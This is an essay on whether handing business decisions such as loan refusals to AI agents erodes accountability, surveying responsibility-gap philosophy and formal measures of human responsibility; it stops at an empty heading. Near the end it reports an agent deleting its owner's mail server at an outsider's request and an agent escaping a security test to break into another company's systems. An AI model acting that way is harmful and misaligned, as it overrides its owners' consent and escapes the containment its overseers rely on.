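# Does delegating business decisions to AI agents erode accountability?

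## What it means to delegate a decision and to answer for it

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools, without a person directing each step. Businesses have begun to give agents decisions that people used to make, such as whether to issue a refund, shortlist a job applicant or refuse a loan. When an employee refuses a loan, the applicant can ask that employee for reasons, and a supervisor, a regulator or a court can act on the answer. Researchers and managers disagree about whether anyone still answers for a decision in this way when an agent makes it, and therefore about which decisions people should keep.

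People who argue about this often quote a page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course, that begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". The evidence for its origin is thin, consisting of one photograph and its owner's account. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter user who had found the page among a father's work papers, and *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (Book and Sword, 2023) dates the post to 17 February 2017. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and an IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy. The failed search proves little, since IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website now prints the sentence above an article, *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025),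 and credits it to a 1979 training manual, but gives no further reference.

Warnings against handing responsibility to machines predate AI agents. Kahn (2024), in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, quotes the Fortune writer Gilbert Burck, who told companies not to "abdicate responsibility to the neat, clean, consistent judgements of the machine". Burck argued that a company that did so would lose easily to smarter competitors, and that capable machines would tempt people to neglect their obligation to make important decisions, including moral ones.

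The IBM page's argument that a computer must not make decisions because it can't answer for them holds only if nobody else can answer in its place. Employers routinely answer for what their employees do, and much of the disagreement is about whether a company can answer for a software agent in the same way.

For example, a small firm applies to a lender for credit. The lender's AI agent reads the firm's accounts and bank statements, orders a credit report and compares the results with the lender's policy. It then refuses the application and sends the letter without any of the lender's employees looking at the file first.

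### Agents, and models that only answer

A language model on its own only returns text. If a loan officer pastes a firm's accounts into a chat window and asks whether the firm looks creditworthy, the reply affects the firm only if the officer acts on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a larger software system that contains one or more language models and acts in an environment. It acts through "tools", which are programs such as a web browser, a database or an email account. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes the change from returning text to taking action as a move from conversation to control. A security agent, for instance, may query a company's infrastructure and then update the record of an incident.

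*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls agentic AI a myth insofar as the term suggests a machine with its own purposes. It describes the technology as a language model with memory, tools and repeated prompting, and argues that what looks like the machine's agency is human agency exercised indirectly. Accountability, it concludes, "does not migrate". *No One to Blame* (2026) focuses on systems that pursue open-ended goals over long periods and whose behaviour people may no longer fully control. Both accounts could be right, since people might remain accountable for what these systems do while having less control over it.

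### From assistive to decisive systems

An assistive system informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. With a decisive system, the output takes effect as the decision unless someone intervenes. Between the clear cases lies a range, which engineers have graded for decades: *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues offer five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user. Applied to the loan, they look like this:

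| Level and user's role | What the person controls | The loan application |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | An officer works through the file and asks the agent to summarise the accounts |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks; can edit the agent's work or take it over | The agent analyses bank statements while the officer rings the owner |
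| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences; can pause the agent but perhaps not take over | The agent runs the assessment and asks how to treat a seasonal dip in sales |
| 4. Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off specified actions | The agent prepares a refusal and waits, if the lender has put refusals on the approval list |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log; has only an emergency off-switch | The agent refuses and sends the letter |

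Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user, from agency, which depends largely on what its tools allow it to do. An agent that can only score credit files, but does so all night unsupervised, has a lot of autonomy and little agency. One that can send letters and move money, but asks before each step, is the reverse. People therefore choose how much autonomy an agent has, since the same capable model can run at level 1 or level 5. In the lending case somebody chose level 5, and a person could answer for that choice.

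Levels 1 and 2 are assistive as long as the officer makes the final credit decision, and level 5 is clearly decisive. Levels 3 and 4 could be either, depending on what the lender has reserved for a person. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scale with a sharper break between assistive and decisive. At one level, the agent can only analyse and recommend. At the next, it can carry out a consequential action after a human approves it, and at the level above that, it can act alone within fixed limits. The agent's role changes from assistive to decisive at the last of these three levels.

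Feng and colleagues worry that approvers who have lost interest will sign whatever they are sent, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. A lender could require a person to approve every refusal by a level 4 system, and the system could still make the decision in practice. The middle of the scale deserves attention because, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

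### Causing, being responsible, being accountable, being liable

To ask who is "responsible" for the refusal is to ask at least four questions at once.

The causal question is the easiest to answer. The agent's output caused the refusal. The manager's decision to install the agent and the developer's design were earlier causes, but causing something does not by itself imply fault.

Moral responsibility, the kind that makes praise or blame fitting, requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most philosophical accounts share. The person must have had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, been able to know and weigh the likely consequences, and been free to act otherwise. Each person involved in the refused loan may fail to meet one of these conditions. Some philosophers conclude that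 such cases create a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for fair blame.

The standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences need not be fines, since an ombudsman with no power to punish can still secure redress, but without the possibility of consequences the actor is only providing information. Publishing an AI agent's logs would therefore fall short of accountability,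 because transparency alone does not oblige anyone to answer questions from a particular forum. Control is not enough either, since a lender can steer its staff with orders and bonuses without ever asking them to justify anything.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adapts this into five required elements: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for calling on the actor to explain, and implications for the actor. The standards are often the weak point for the refused firm, because a refusal is hard to contest without knowing what a correct assessment would have looked like.

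Someone can be accountable without being blameworthy. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains the difference through two ways a person can answer for their conduct, justification and excuse. A manager who offers a justification denies that the conduct was faulty, for example by showing that the firm could not have carried the debt. A manager who offers an excuse admits the fault but disputes the blame, for example by showing that the developer had concealed a defect.

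Liability, finally, is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. It can exist without moral fault, as when strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage that care would not have prevented. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, reports that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum advised keeping accountability distinct from liability to compensate. Compensation addresses the harm to the victim, but accountability concerns what everyone involved did. For example, a lender might pay the firm a settlement and never find out why its agent refused the loan.

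### Consequential decisions and visible ones

A decision is consequential when it significantly affects someone's money, job, health, rights or access to a service, or when reversing it would be costly. How consequential it seems depends largely on whose losses are counted. In an article on IBM's website, Bonderud reports that Guy Pearce, a consultant, treats automated lending as a low-stakes use. The worst outcome Pearce considers is that a borrower defaults and the lender has to go to court. That is the worst outcome for the lender, but it leaves out the sound firm that cannot pay its staff because it was mistakenly refused a loan.

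European data protection law uses a similar threshold. Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals a right against decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticises the rule for giving no clear measure of "significant".

A decision is visible when someone in a position to question it can find out that it was made, what it was, on what grounds, and under whose authority. The firm learns of the refusal from the letter, but perhaps learns only the outcome. Smaller choices inside the process are harder to see. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a level 4 research agent ignores articles it cannot open. If a lending agent ignored a set of accounts it could not read, that omission might settle the application without anyone recording it as a decision. *Accountability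 Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* raises the sensible question of whether someone can see a consequential change before later work builds on it.

### Who might answer for the refused loan

The developer built the agent but has never seen this firm's file. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It sets the credit policy and keeps the money the agent saves. Inside the lender, a manager approved the agent's use and probably its level of autonomy. A reviewer may check a sample of finished cases, or may be able to stop a letter before it goes out. When the firm's owner calls, an employee who had no part in the refusal has to explain it.

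Some bank employees already have to answer for decisions they don't make. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 workers who used AI systems. Five worked in finance, where automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans and staff passed on the result. The paper calls this pattern an asymmetry between accountability and authority. On a strict reading of Bovens, though, the employee who passes on the result is not accountable at all, because accountability means justifying one's own conduct, and this employee can only describe somebody else's system.

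When many people contributed to an outcome, outsiders struggle to tell who should answer for which part, which is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens lists four ways a forum can deal with it. It can call the whole organisation to account, without sorting out individual responsibility. It can call the person at the top, who then questions those below. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which Bovens thinks is morally crude except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their actual contribution. This last method is the fairest, but it requires the most knowledge of what happened inside the organisation. The first is the most practical for the refused firm, because it can complain about the lender without knowing who configured what.

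Now suppose that the agent only recommends refusal and a loan officer decides. The people who answer for the decision now include someone who has read the file, could have approved the loan and can explain why they didn't. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Trystan Goetze points out that the applicant then has someone to ask for reasons and, if the reasons are poor, can complain to a supervisor or regulator. The developer now answers for the quality of the advice, and the manager for whether the officer had the time and information to disagree with it. The lender's responsibility hardly changes. If the officer accepts every recommendation without reading it, however, the officer's involvement adds very little accountability.

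### Two positions

One side holds that consequential decisions should stay with people because nobody can answer for a decision they did not make. Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, argues that to be answerable a person must have understood the context, weighed the trade-offs and been able to choose differently. An audit trail can record every input and output without showing who understood what was happening. Shabad's test is whether a senior leader, without documents and under hostile questioning, could defend the reasoning behind a decision made three years earlier. The main example is Danske Bank, whose directors could not answer some of the Danish regulator's questions. The case shows how damaging it is to be unable to answer, but the essay does not attribute that failure to automation, and people can evidently fail the test without using an AI agent. Better accuracy would not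 satisfy this side because, as Goetze observes, even the most accurate system will sometimes be wrong, and then someone needs to be accountable.

Masley argues the opposite of the IBM sentence in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. Masley sees accountability as a way to improve behaviour and prevent harm, and thinks computers are far better suited to it than people. A company can watch everything its software does and reprogram it at the first sign of trouble, which would be a monstrous way to treat an employee. The organisation behind the software is also easy to identify. A driver who runs over a pet may speed away unidentified, but a driverless car has its maker's name on the door. Masley's concern is whether someone can find and fix a fault, whereas Shabad wants a person who can give reasons. The legal scholar Aziz Huq reaches a similar preference to Masley's from studying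 government decisions. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Huq sees no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to remedy, and would rather improve flawed machines than replace them with people. Huq accepts, however, that humans may make some decisions better than algorithms can.

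## Philosophical arguments about whether responsibility is lost

Philosophers' worries about AI and blame largely go back to a short paper about machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer's manual specifies what the machine will do, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for what it does within that specification. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases responsibility follows control, and Matthias argues that learning machines can leave nobody with enough of it. The argument runs roughly like this:

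1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have known the relevant facts.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use follows rules that its maker did not write, and neither maker nor operator can reliably predict what it will do.
3. So for some of the harms such machines cause, neither the maker nor the operator had the control and knowledge that fair blame requires.
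4. Nobody else had them either.
5. It is therefore not fair to blame anyone for those harms.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks society must either face it or stop using the machines, and he rejects the second option as unrealistic.

Much of the paper explains how makers gradually lose control of their systems. A programmer who writes every instruction can explain the program and correct it. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from written rules, the programmer no longer sets the order of operations but can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so its maker has to test it to infer what it has learned. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, makes testing less informative because the system keeps changing while people use it and has to make mistakes to improve. Finally, a software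 agent acts out of its maker's sight, and the maker may not hear of a fault until much later.

Matthias imagines a lift that has learned the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, who therefore misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias thinks statistics about how well most lifts perform don't help, because they can't rule out a particular error.

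This seems too quick. People often blame someone for running a known risk without expecting them to have foreseen the particular victim. They would blame a restaurant that stores meat badly, even though it can't predict which customer will fall ill. Similarly, a lender that knows how often its agent refuses sound firms knows enough to answer for that error rate. Matthias concedes something close to this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers.

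Another of Matthias's examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer, fits business decisions poorly. Matthias points out that the system exists for places where no human expert is available to check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. The lender in the earlier example has loan officers but has decided that their time costs too much, and somebody can answer for that decision.

The argument is stronger when an agent chooses its own steps. Many current agents run on a language model that doesn't learn while it works, but they can still surprise their makers because their next step depends on what they find. Suppose the lender gives its agent a web browser and tells it to assess applications and keep defaults low. The agent searches for news about an applicant, finds a report about an insolvent company with almost the same name, and refuses the loan. Nobody told it to look for news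 or anticipated this mistake.

### Four gaps

The gap Matthias described concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call it the culpability gap and distinguish it from three others. A culpability gap arises when everyone involved in a harm has a legitimate excuse. In the mistaken-name refusal, the engineer tested the agent properly, the manager relied on the tests, and no loan officer saw the file. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think such gaps matter partly because people who can count on having an excuse have less reason to take care. Victims are also less likely to receive compensation, and their anger has no proper target.

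A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain to one another why they acted as they did. The paper's example is a doctor who relies on an AI system and can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. At the lender, an employee who calls the firm's owner may not know that a news report counted against the application. The gap can arise even if the developer understands the system, because the developer may keep the details secret to protect its business.

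Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the term "public accountability gap" only to politicians, civil servants and others with a public function. By this definition, a private lender can't have such a gap, although a state development bank could. In older public agencies, the officials who dealt with citizens had discretion over individual cases. Digital systems move that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whose work the public rarely sees. When a private lender delegates loan decisions to an AI agent, judgement similarly passes from loan officers to the people who write the agent's instructions, whom a regulator may find harder to identify and question.

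The active responsibility gap concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. One manager at the lender might believe that fast decisions benefit customers and that wrongful refusals are someone else's concern. Another might know better but lack the training to spot the problem, or give in to pressure from superiors to cut costs. Closing this gap can also help close the culpability gap, because a manager who understands an agent's limits and uses it anyway can't plead ignorance.

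One of these gaps can exist without the others. Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI creates no culpability gap but does create gaps in accountability and active responsibility. This plausibly describes many business uses, where a manager may be to blame for deploying an agent carelessly but still be unable to explain any particular refusal. Agents that write to customers in an employee's name add another complication. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes a "proxy gap", which arises when an agent represents a person but acts partly on its own, weakening that person's knowledge and control.

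### Organisations that lost track of responsibility without AI

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He argued that individual officials could still be responsible, and that each should be judged by what they contributed and what excuses they had.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposedly new gap is the same as this old problem, unless one accepts that a collective can itself be responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, but they think AI makes these gaps worse because it is opaque. An investigator can ask ten employees what each knew and intended, but if an agent did the work of eight of them, the investigator can question only two people and has to interpret a log for the rest.

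Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and added three other barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, so a fault doesn't seem like anyone's mistake. People blame the computer and look no further for who is responsible. Software companies keep ownership of their products but disclaim liability for what the products do. In the case of the refused firm, the developer might describe the mix-up of names as a known limitation of language models, the employee on the phone might blame "the system", and the contract between lender and developer might exclude damages. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Nissenbaum in warning that, with autonomous agents, responsibility may become too diffuse to have any effect.

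The anthropologist Madeleine Elish noticed that blame for an automated system's failure sometimes concentrates on a person who had little control over it, instead of spreading. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, because the person absorbs blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation. Keeping a human in the loop can put someone in this position. In an early version of a paper on responsibility for AI, Porter, Ryan and Habli warn that the nearest operator may unfairly absorb blame for malfunctions that the operator could neither control nor understand. At the lender, this could happen to a reviewer who has thirty seconds for each refusal.

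In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that separate the people affected by a decision from anyone able to change it. For example, airline staff at a departure gate have to apply a policy they didn't write, and an angry passenger can't reach the people who wrote it. Shouting at the staff doesn't change the policy, and the airline may never learn that the policy is bad. An AI agent that sends refusals from an unmonitored address would work in much the same way.

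A responsibility gap in the strict sense exists when no one could fairly be blamed even if every fact were known. Crumple zones and sinks are not gaps in this sense, because someone often could fairly be blamed, such as the executive who set the 30-second review or closed the complaints line. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same paper, accordingly treats overloading some people with responsibility and letting others evade it as separate injustices.

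The two problems also need different remedies, because better records can help correct misplaced blame but can't make someone responsible when no one is. The problems are easy to confuse because everyone involved has an interest in claiming that there is a gap. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) observe that weapons manufacturers usually say the user is responsible, while the commander who used the weapon may say it malfunctioned.

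### The decision to deploy

Some philosophers deny the responsibility gap by disputing Matthias's claim that nobody had enough control. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, even if they don't control each movement, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take a similar view of companies. In their example, a manager who puts a car on the road, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, is to blame for the result. They are less confident about blaming developers, who have less power over such decisions.

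Philosophy News argues that a company that deploys an AI system can't deflect blame by saying that the model learned something nobody programmed, because the company typically controls the system's goals, guardrails and monitoring, and how problems reach a person.

This reply is strong in the lending case because somebody gave the agent a browser and a vague target, then let its refusals go out unchecked. It still holds even though the agent itself chose to search for news. But the manager is then to blame for exposing every applicant to a risk of error without adequate protection, rather than for wrongly judging this firm insolvent. The manager would be just as blameworthy if, by luck, no mistake had occurred.

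The reply is weaker when the deployer has been careful. Suppose the lender tested the agent for months, checked a sample of its refusals and found that it made fewer mistakes than its loan officers, but the mix-up of names still happened. Using such an agent is hard to call reckless if relying on loan officers would harm more firms. It seems more plausible that nobody is to blame for this refusal, which concedes a small gap in responsibility. The lender would still owe the firm a correction, and it would become blameworthy if it learned of the mistake and changed nothing.

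*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) denies that there is even a small responsibility gap and calls the idea a mirage. It argues that a system built on optimisation can't bear responsibility, so all of it stays with designers, deployers and operators. The premise is widely accepted. Porter and colleagues also hold that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because they cannot choose to act otherwise, though they think institutions can be. But it doesn't follow that people bear all the responsibility. A river can't be blamed for a flood, and there may be no person to blame either. Matthias never claimed that the machine takes over the blame, only that people lack the control that would make it fair to blame them.

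*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology, and emphasises a corrective, forward-looking kind of responsibility. On this view, the refused firm can hold the lender responsible by demanding that it reopen the file and stop the agent from relying on unverified news. This works however freely the agent chose its steps, because the lender can correct a mistake without having predicted it. The argument is close to Masley's reason for thinking computers are easier to hold accountable than people. But Matthias asked a different question, which was whether anyone deserves blame for what has already happened.

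### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. The argument begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the child's parents an answer when they ask what happened, even if it is only that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control.

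People have what Kiener calls strict moral answerability for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they weren't at fault. Unlike strict liability, this requires them only to give an answer, and someone who took due care can still escape blame.

Many people meet these conditions when AI causes harm. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software for a self-driving car that speeds up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the poor grip occur together. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, since sharing responsibility does not reduce anyone's part in it. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga,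 2026) conflicts with this view. Its proof that no scheme of individual accountability works for sufficiently autonomous agents requires responsibility to be divided up completely among the participants.

In the lending case, the engineer, the manager and the person who wrote the agent's instructions would all owe the firm an answer. Kiener admits that questioning everyone is impractical and singling out one of them is arbitrary. One solution is for a suitably placed person to volunteer. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) makes a related proposal for medicine, where those involved would take on some responsibility for errors they are not strictly to blame for. In business it may be simpler to call the lender to account as an organisation.

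Kiener answers the objection that answerability is a poor substitute for blame by arguing that a gap exists only if responsibility is missing and people need it. If everyone involved already had to answer to victims, Kiener argues, it is unclear what blame would add, and the inquiry could still lead to blame if it uncovered a fault. This argument depends heavily on the quality of the answers. "We did our best" means something when a driver says it to a child's parents, but it would mean less if a lender printed it on every refusal. Bovens's definition of accountability also includes the possibility of consequences, which Kiener's answerability does not guarantee.

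An agent's freedom to choose its steps doesn't obviously undermine Kiener's view. The engineer and the manager still contributed to the outcome, and the agent can't answer for it in their place. The requirement of a prior obligation is a bigger problem for the view. Wrongly refusing a loan to a sound firm is a familiar risk of lending, and everyone involved had a duty to guard against it. But an agent with a browser and an email account might do something that isn't a familiar risk of lending. For example, it might ask the firm's suppliers whether the firm pays its bills, which could start a rumour that ruins it. Kiener could reply that giving an agent an email account creates a duty to guard against the misuse of email. But the more tools an agent has, the more general that duty becomes, until it is hardly more specific than a duty to prevent harm, and Kiener explicitly says the relevant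 obligations are narrower than that.

### Agents that set off other agents

When agents act on one another's output, the number of people involved grows further, and responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. In one case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. People tended to treat the owner as responsible, but the agents didn't reliably behave as though they answered to their owners. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that an agent's behaviour may combine the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model generated, and the output of tools and other agents.

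*Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026) examines responsibility cascades, in which a series of decisions by linked systems obscures who or what caused the outcome. It observes that people can no longer monitor fast systems in real time, so organisations are beginning to use other automated systems to monitor and control them. The difficulty of tracing causes through a cascade is mostly the problem of many hands again. The disappearance of the human supervisor is a more substantial addition, because Himmelreich's commander and the lender's manager are responsible on the grounds that they oversee something. If one agent gathers the evidence, another decides and a third checks the decision, each manager may oversee only one part and reasonably assume that the checking agent covers the rest.

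A person still chose to connect the agents, and that is a decision to deploy them. The reply that people choose to use these systems therefore holds as long as one person or body is in charge of the whole arrangement. It fails if the agents belong to different companies and found each other through a marketplace. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in robotics, called a consent gap, where no identifiable consent, given directly or passed down a chain of delegation, covers the specific thing a robot does. The reply would also fail for an agent that outlives its owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* raises this possibility for an AI that people have come to rely on to settle disputes, though few businesses are likely to use an agent that nobody owns.

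### Gaps that might be welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are good. Moral considerations sometimes conflict so badly that every option wrongs someone. People may cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the psychological burden. Passing the choice to a machine could remove that burden instead of moving it to another person, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

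Redundancies may be the best business example. A manager who has to dismiss one of ten equally good employees faces a painful choice with no right answer, and might be glad to let an agent make it. But when an agent wrongly refuses a loan because of a mix-up of names, there was a right answer, and accepting the gap would only excuse the error. Most decisions that businesses delegate seem closer to the loan than to the redundancy. Even with redundancies, the manager gets the relief while the person dismissed bears the loss, and that person may want somebody to have found the decision difficult.

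Danaher's case is also weaker when the agent picks its own steps, because it is strongest when someone has recognised a choice as tragic and deliberately handed it over. An agent told to cut a department's costs might decide that one employee should be dismissed, and the manager who gave the instruction may never have realised that it involved such a choice. If the manager did realise, anyone who thinks deployers remain responsible will say the manager is responsible for delegating the choice.

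According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that responsibility gaps can be acceptable. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this as long as engineers took all reasonable precautions. AI could be acceptable on the same terms if it lowers the overall risk and keeps the risk to each individual as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that leaving the standard to engineers would let them decide when to excuse themselves. This is a good objection to accepting such gaps now, but it would be much weaker if regulators set a standard and the lender could show that it had met it.

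### Calling agents autonomous

The vocabulary used to describe AI agents may also help produce the responsibility gap. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers call a system autonomous when it works without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers in the Kantian tradition use the word for a rational being's capacity to govern itself by principles it has endorsed. Only the philosophers' kind of autonomy makes anyone responsible, and no current AI system has it. When a company explains a failure by saying that its agent acted autonomously, it appears to have identified a culprit, and nobody asks who set the agent's permissions. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes the ethical risk to the displacement of human responsibility rather than to the autonomy of machines.

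*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* gives an example from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed each of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. The agent was still pursuing its assigned task, so saying it "went rogue" misplaces accountability.

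Medsker and Virmani add that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators whom the marketing leaves out. These workers correct the system's mistakes but can face liability when it fails, which would make them a hidden crumple zone. Companies can also shift blame onto customers. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* criticises the suggestion that irresponsible users are the problem when, for example, the companion app Replika had no effective age verification.

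The charge is a convincing criticism of bad explanations, though it shows how the word could hide human choices, not how often companies use it to do so. It can also go too far. Medsker and Virmani write that an apparent decision by a system always results from objectives and limits that people chose. In the mistaken-name refusal, people chose to give the agent a browser, but nobody chose the search or the inference it drew from the result. Treating every such step as a hidden human decision would make the engineer who enabled the browser answerable for whatever the agent later did with it, even though that engineer may have had no say in whether the lender checked refusals before sending them.

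## Formal models of how much of a decision is human

A lender that has a loan officer review its AI agent's recommendations can tell a regulator that a person makes the decision. Whether that is true depends on how often, and how well, the officer overrides the agent. A few researchers have tried to express this mathematically, so that an organisation could calculate how much of a decision is human, who should have authority over it, or whether anyone can fairly bear responsibility for it.

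### The human share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's contribution by how poorly an observer could predict the final action from the machine's output alone. Their measure is zero if the observer could always predict the action correctly.

Their formula uses entropy, which is the average uncertainty about something, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of zero. If the possible results have probabilities p, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p. Let Y be the machine's output and Z the action finally taken. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the output, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The human share is then

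Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

It runs from 0, when the output settles the action, to 1, when the action has nothing to do with the output.

Suppose the lender's agent recommends refusal for half of all applications, and the officer overrides a random 5% of recommendations to refuse and 5% of recommendations to lend. Half of the applications still end in refusal, so the uncertainty in the decision, H(Z), is one bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 95% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, so the human share is about 0.29. If the officer overrides only 1% of recommendations, the share falls to about 0.08. The score is not the proportion of decisions the officer changed, and a manager who reported "29% human responsibility" to a board would probably mislead it.

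A bigger weakness is that the formula treats whatever the machine's output doesn't explain as the person's contribution, even if it is random. The officer in this example scored above 0 without adding any judgement. An officer who ignored the agent and tossed a coin for every file would score 1, while one who read every file closely and agreed with every recommendation would score 0, the same as one who signed without reading. If the agent was wrong in 5% of cases of each kind and the officer corrected exactly those, the score would again be 0.29.

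Douer and Meyer mostly apply the formula to an ideal reviewer, who weighs the machine's output sensibly against independent evidence. They prove that this reviewer's share falls as the machine gets better at telling the two kinds of case apart. In their calculations, the share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person, and is close to zero when it is three times as good. The share falls because a sensible reviewer should defer to a much better machine, not because the reviewer is lazy. They conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be futile and may turn the reviewer into a moral crumple zone. Their model also gives the same share whether the person must approve each action or only has the chance to stop it, although it ignores time pressure.

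There is an exception when the person and the machine's designers have different priorities. An officer who is much more concerned than the designers were about refusing a sound firm has reason to overrule even a very accurate agent. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, a large difference in priorities raises the human share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

A high score does not necessarily mean good decisions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory test of the measure in which people who were poor at a sorting task but had an accurate system scored 46%, when the ideal was 12%. They would have done better by following the system every time. A company that set its reviewers a target for this score could therefore get worse decisions.

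The formula also needs many decisions, so it can't deal with a complaint about one refusal. For single cases, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two scores, one for how much of the information behind the decision came from the person and one for how reasonable the person's action was. In their example, a system flags an item. The flag has a 72% chance of being right based on the system's evidence alone, 1% based on the reviewer's alone, and 8% based on both. The reviewer ignores the flag, which turns out to be right. The reviewer scores 79% for information and 100% for reasonableness, despite the bad result.

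This largely deals with random departures, since an officer who overruled a well-founded recommendation on a whim would score close to zero for reasonableness. But someone has to assign a value to each outcome, and the score depends on the units they use. It equals e^(U − U*), where U is the expected payoff of the chosen action and U* is that of the best one. An action one unit worse than the best scores 0.37, but if the analyst expresses the same loss as ten units, the score is practically zero.

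### Authority and the incentive to investigate

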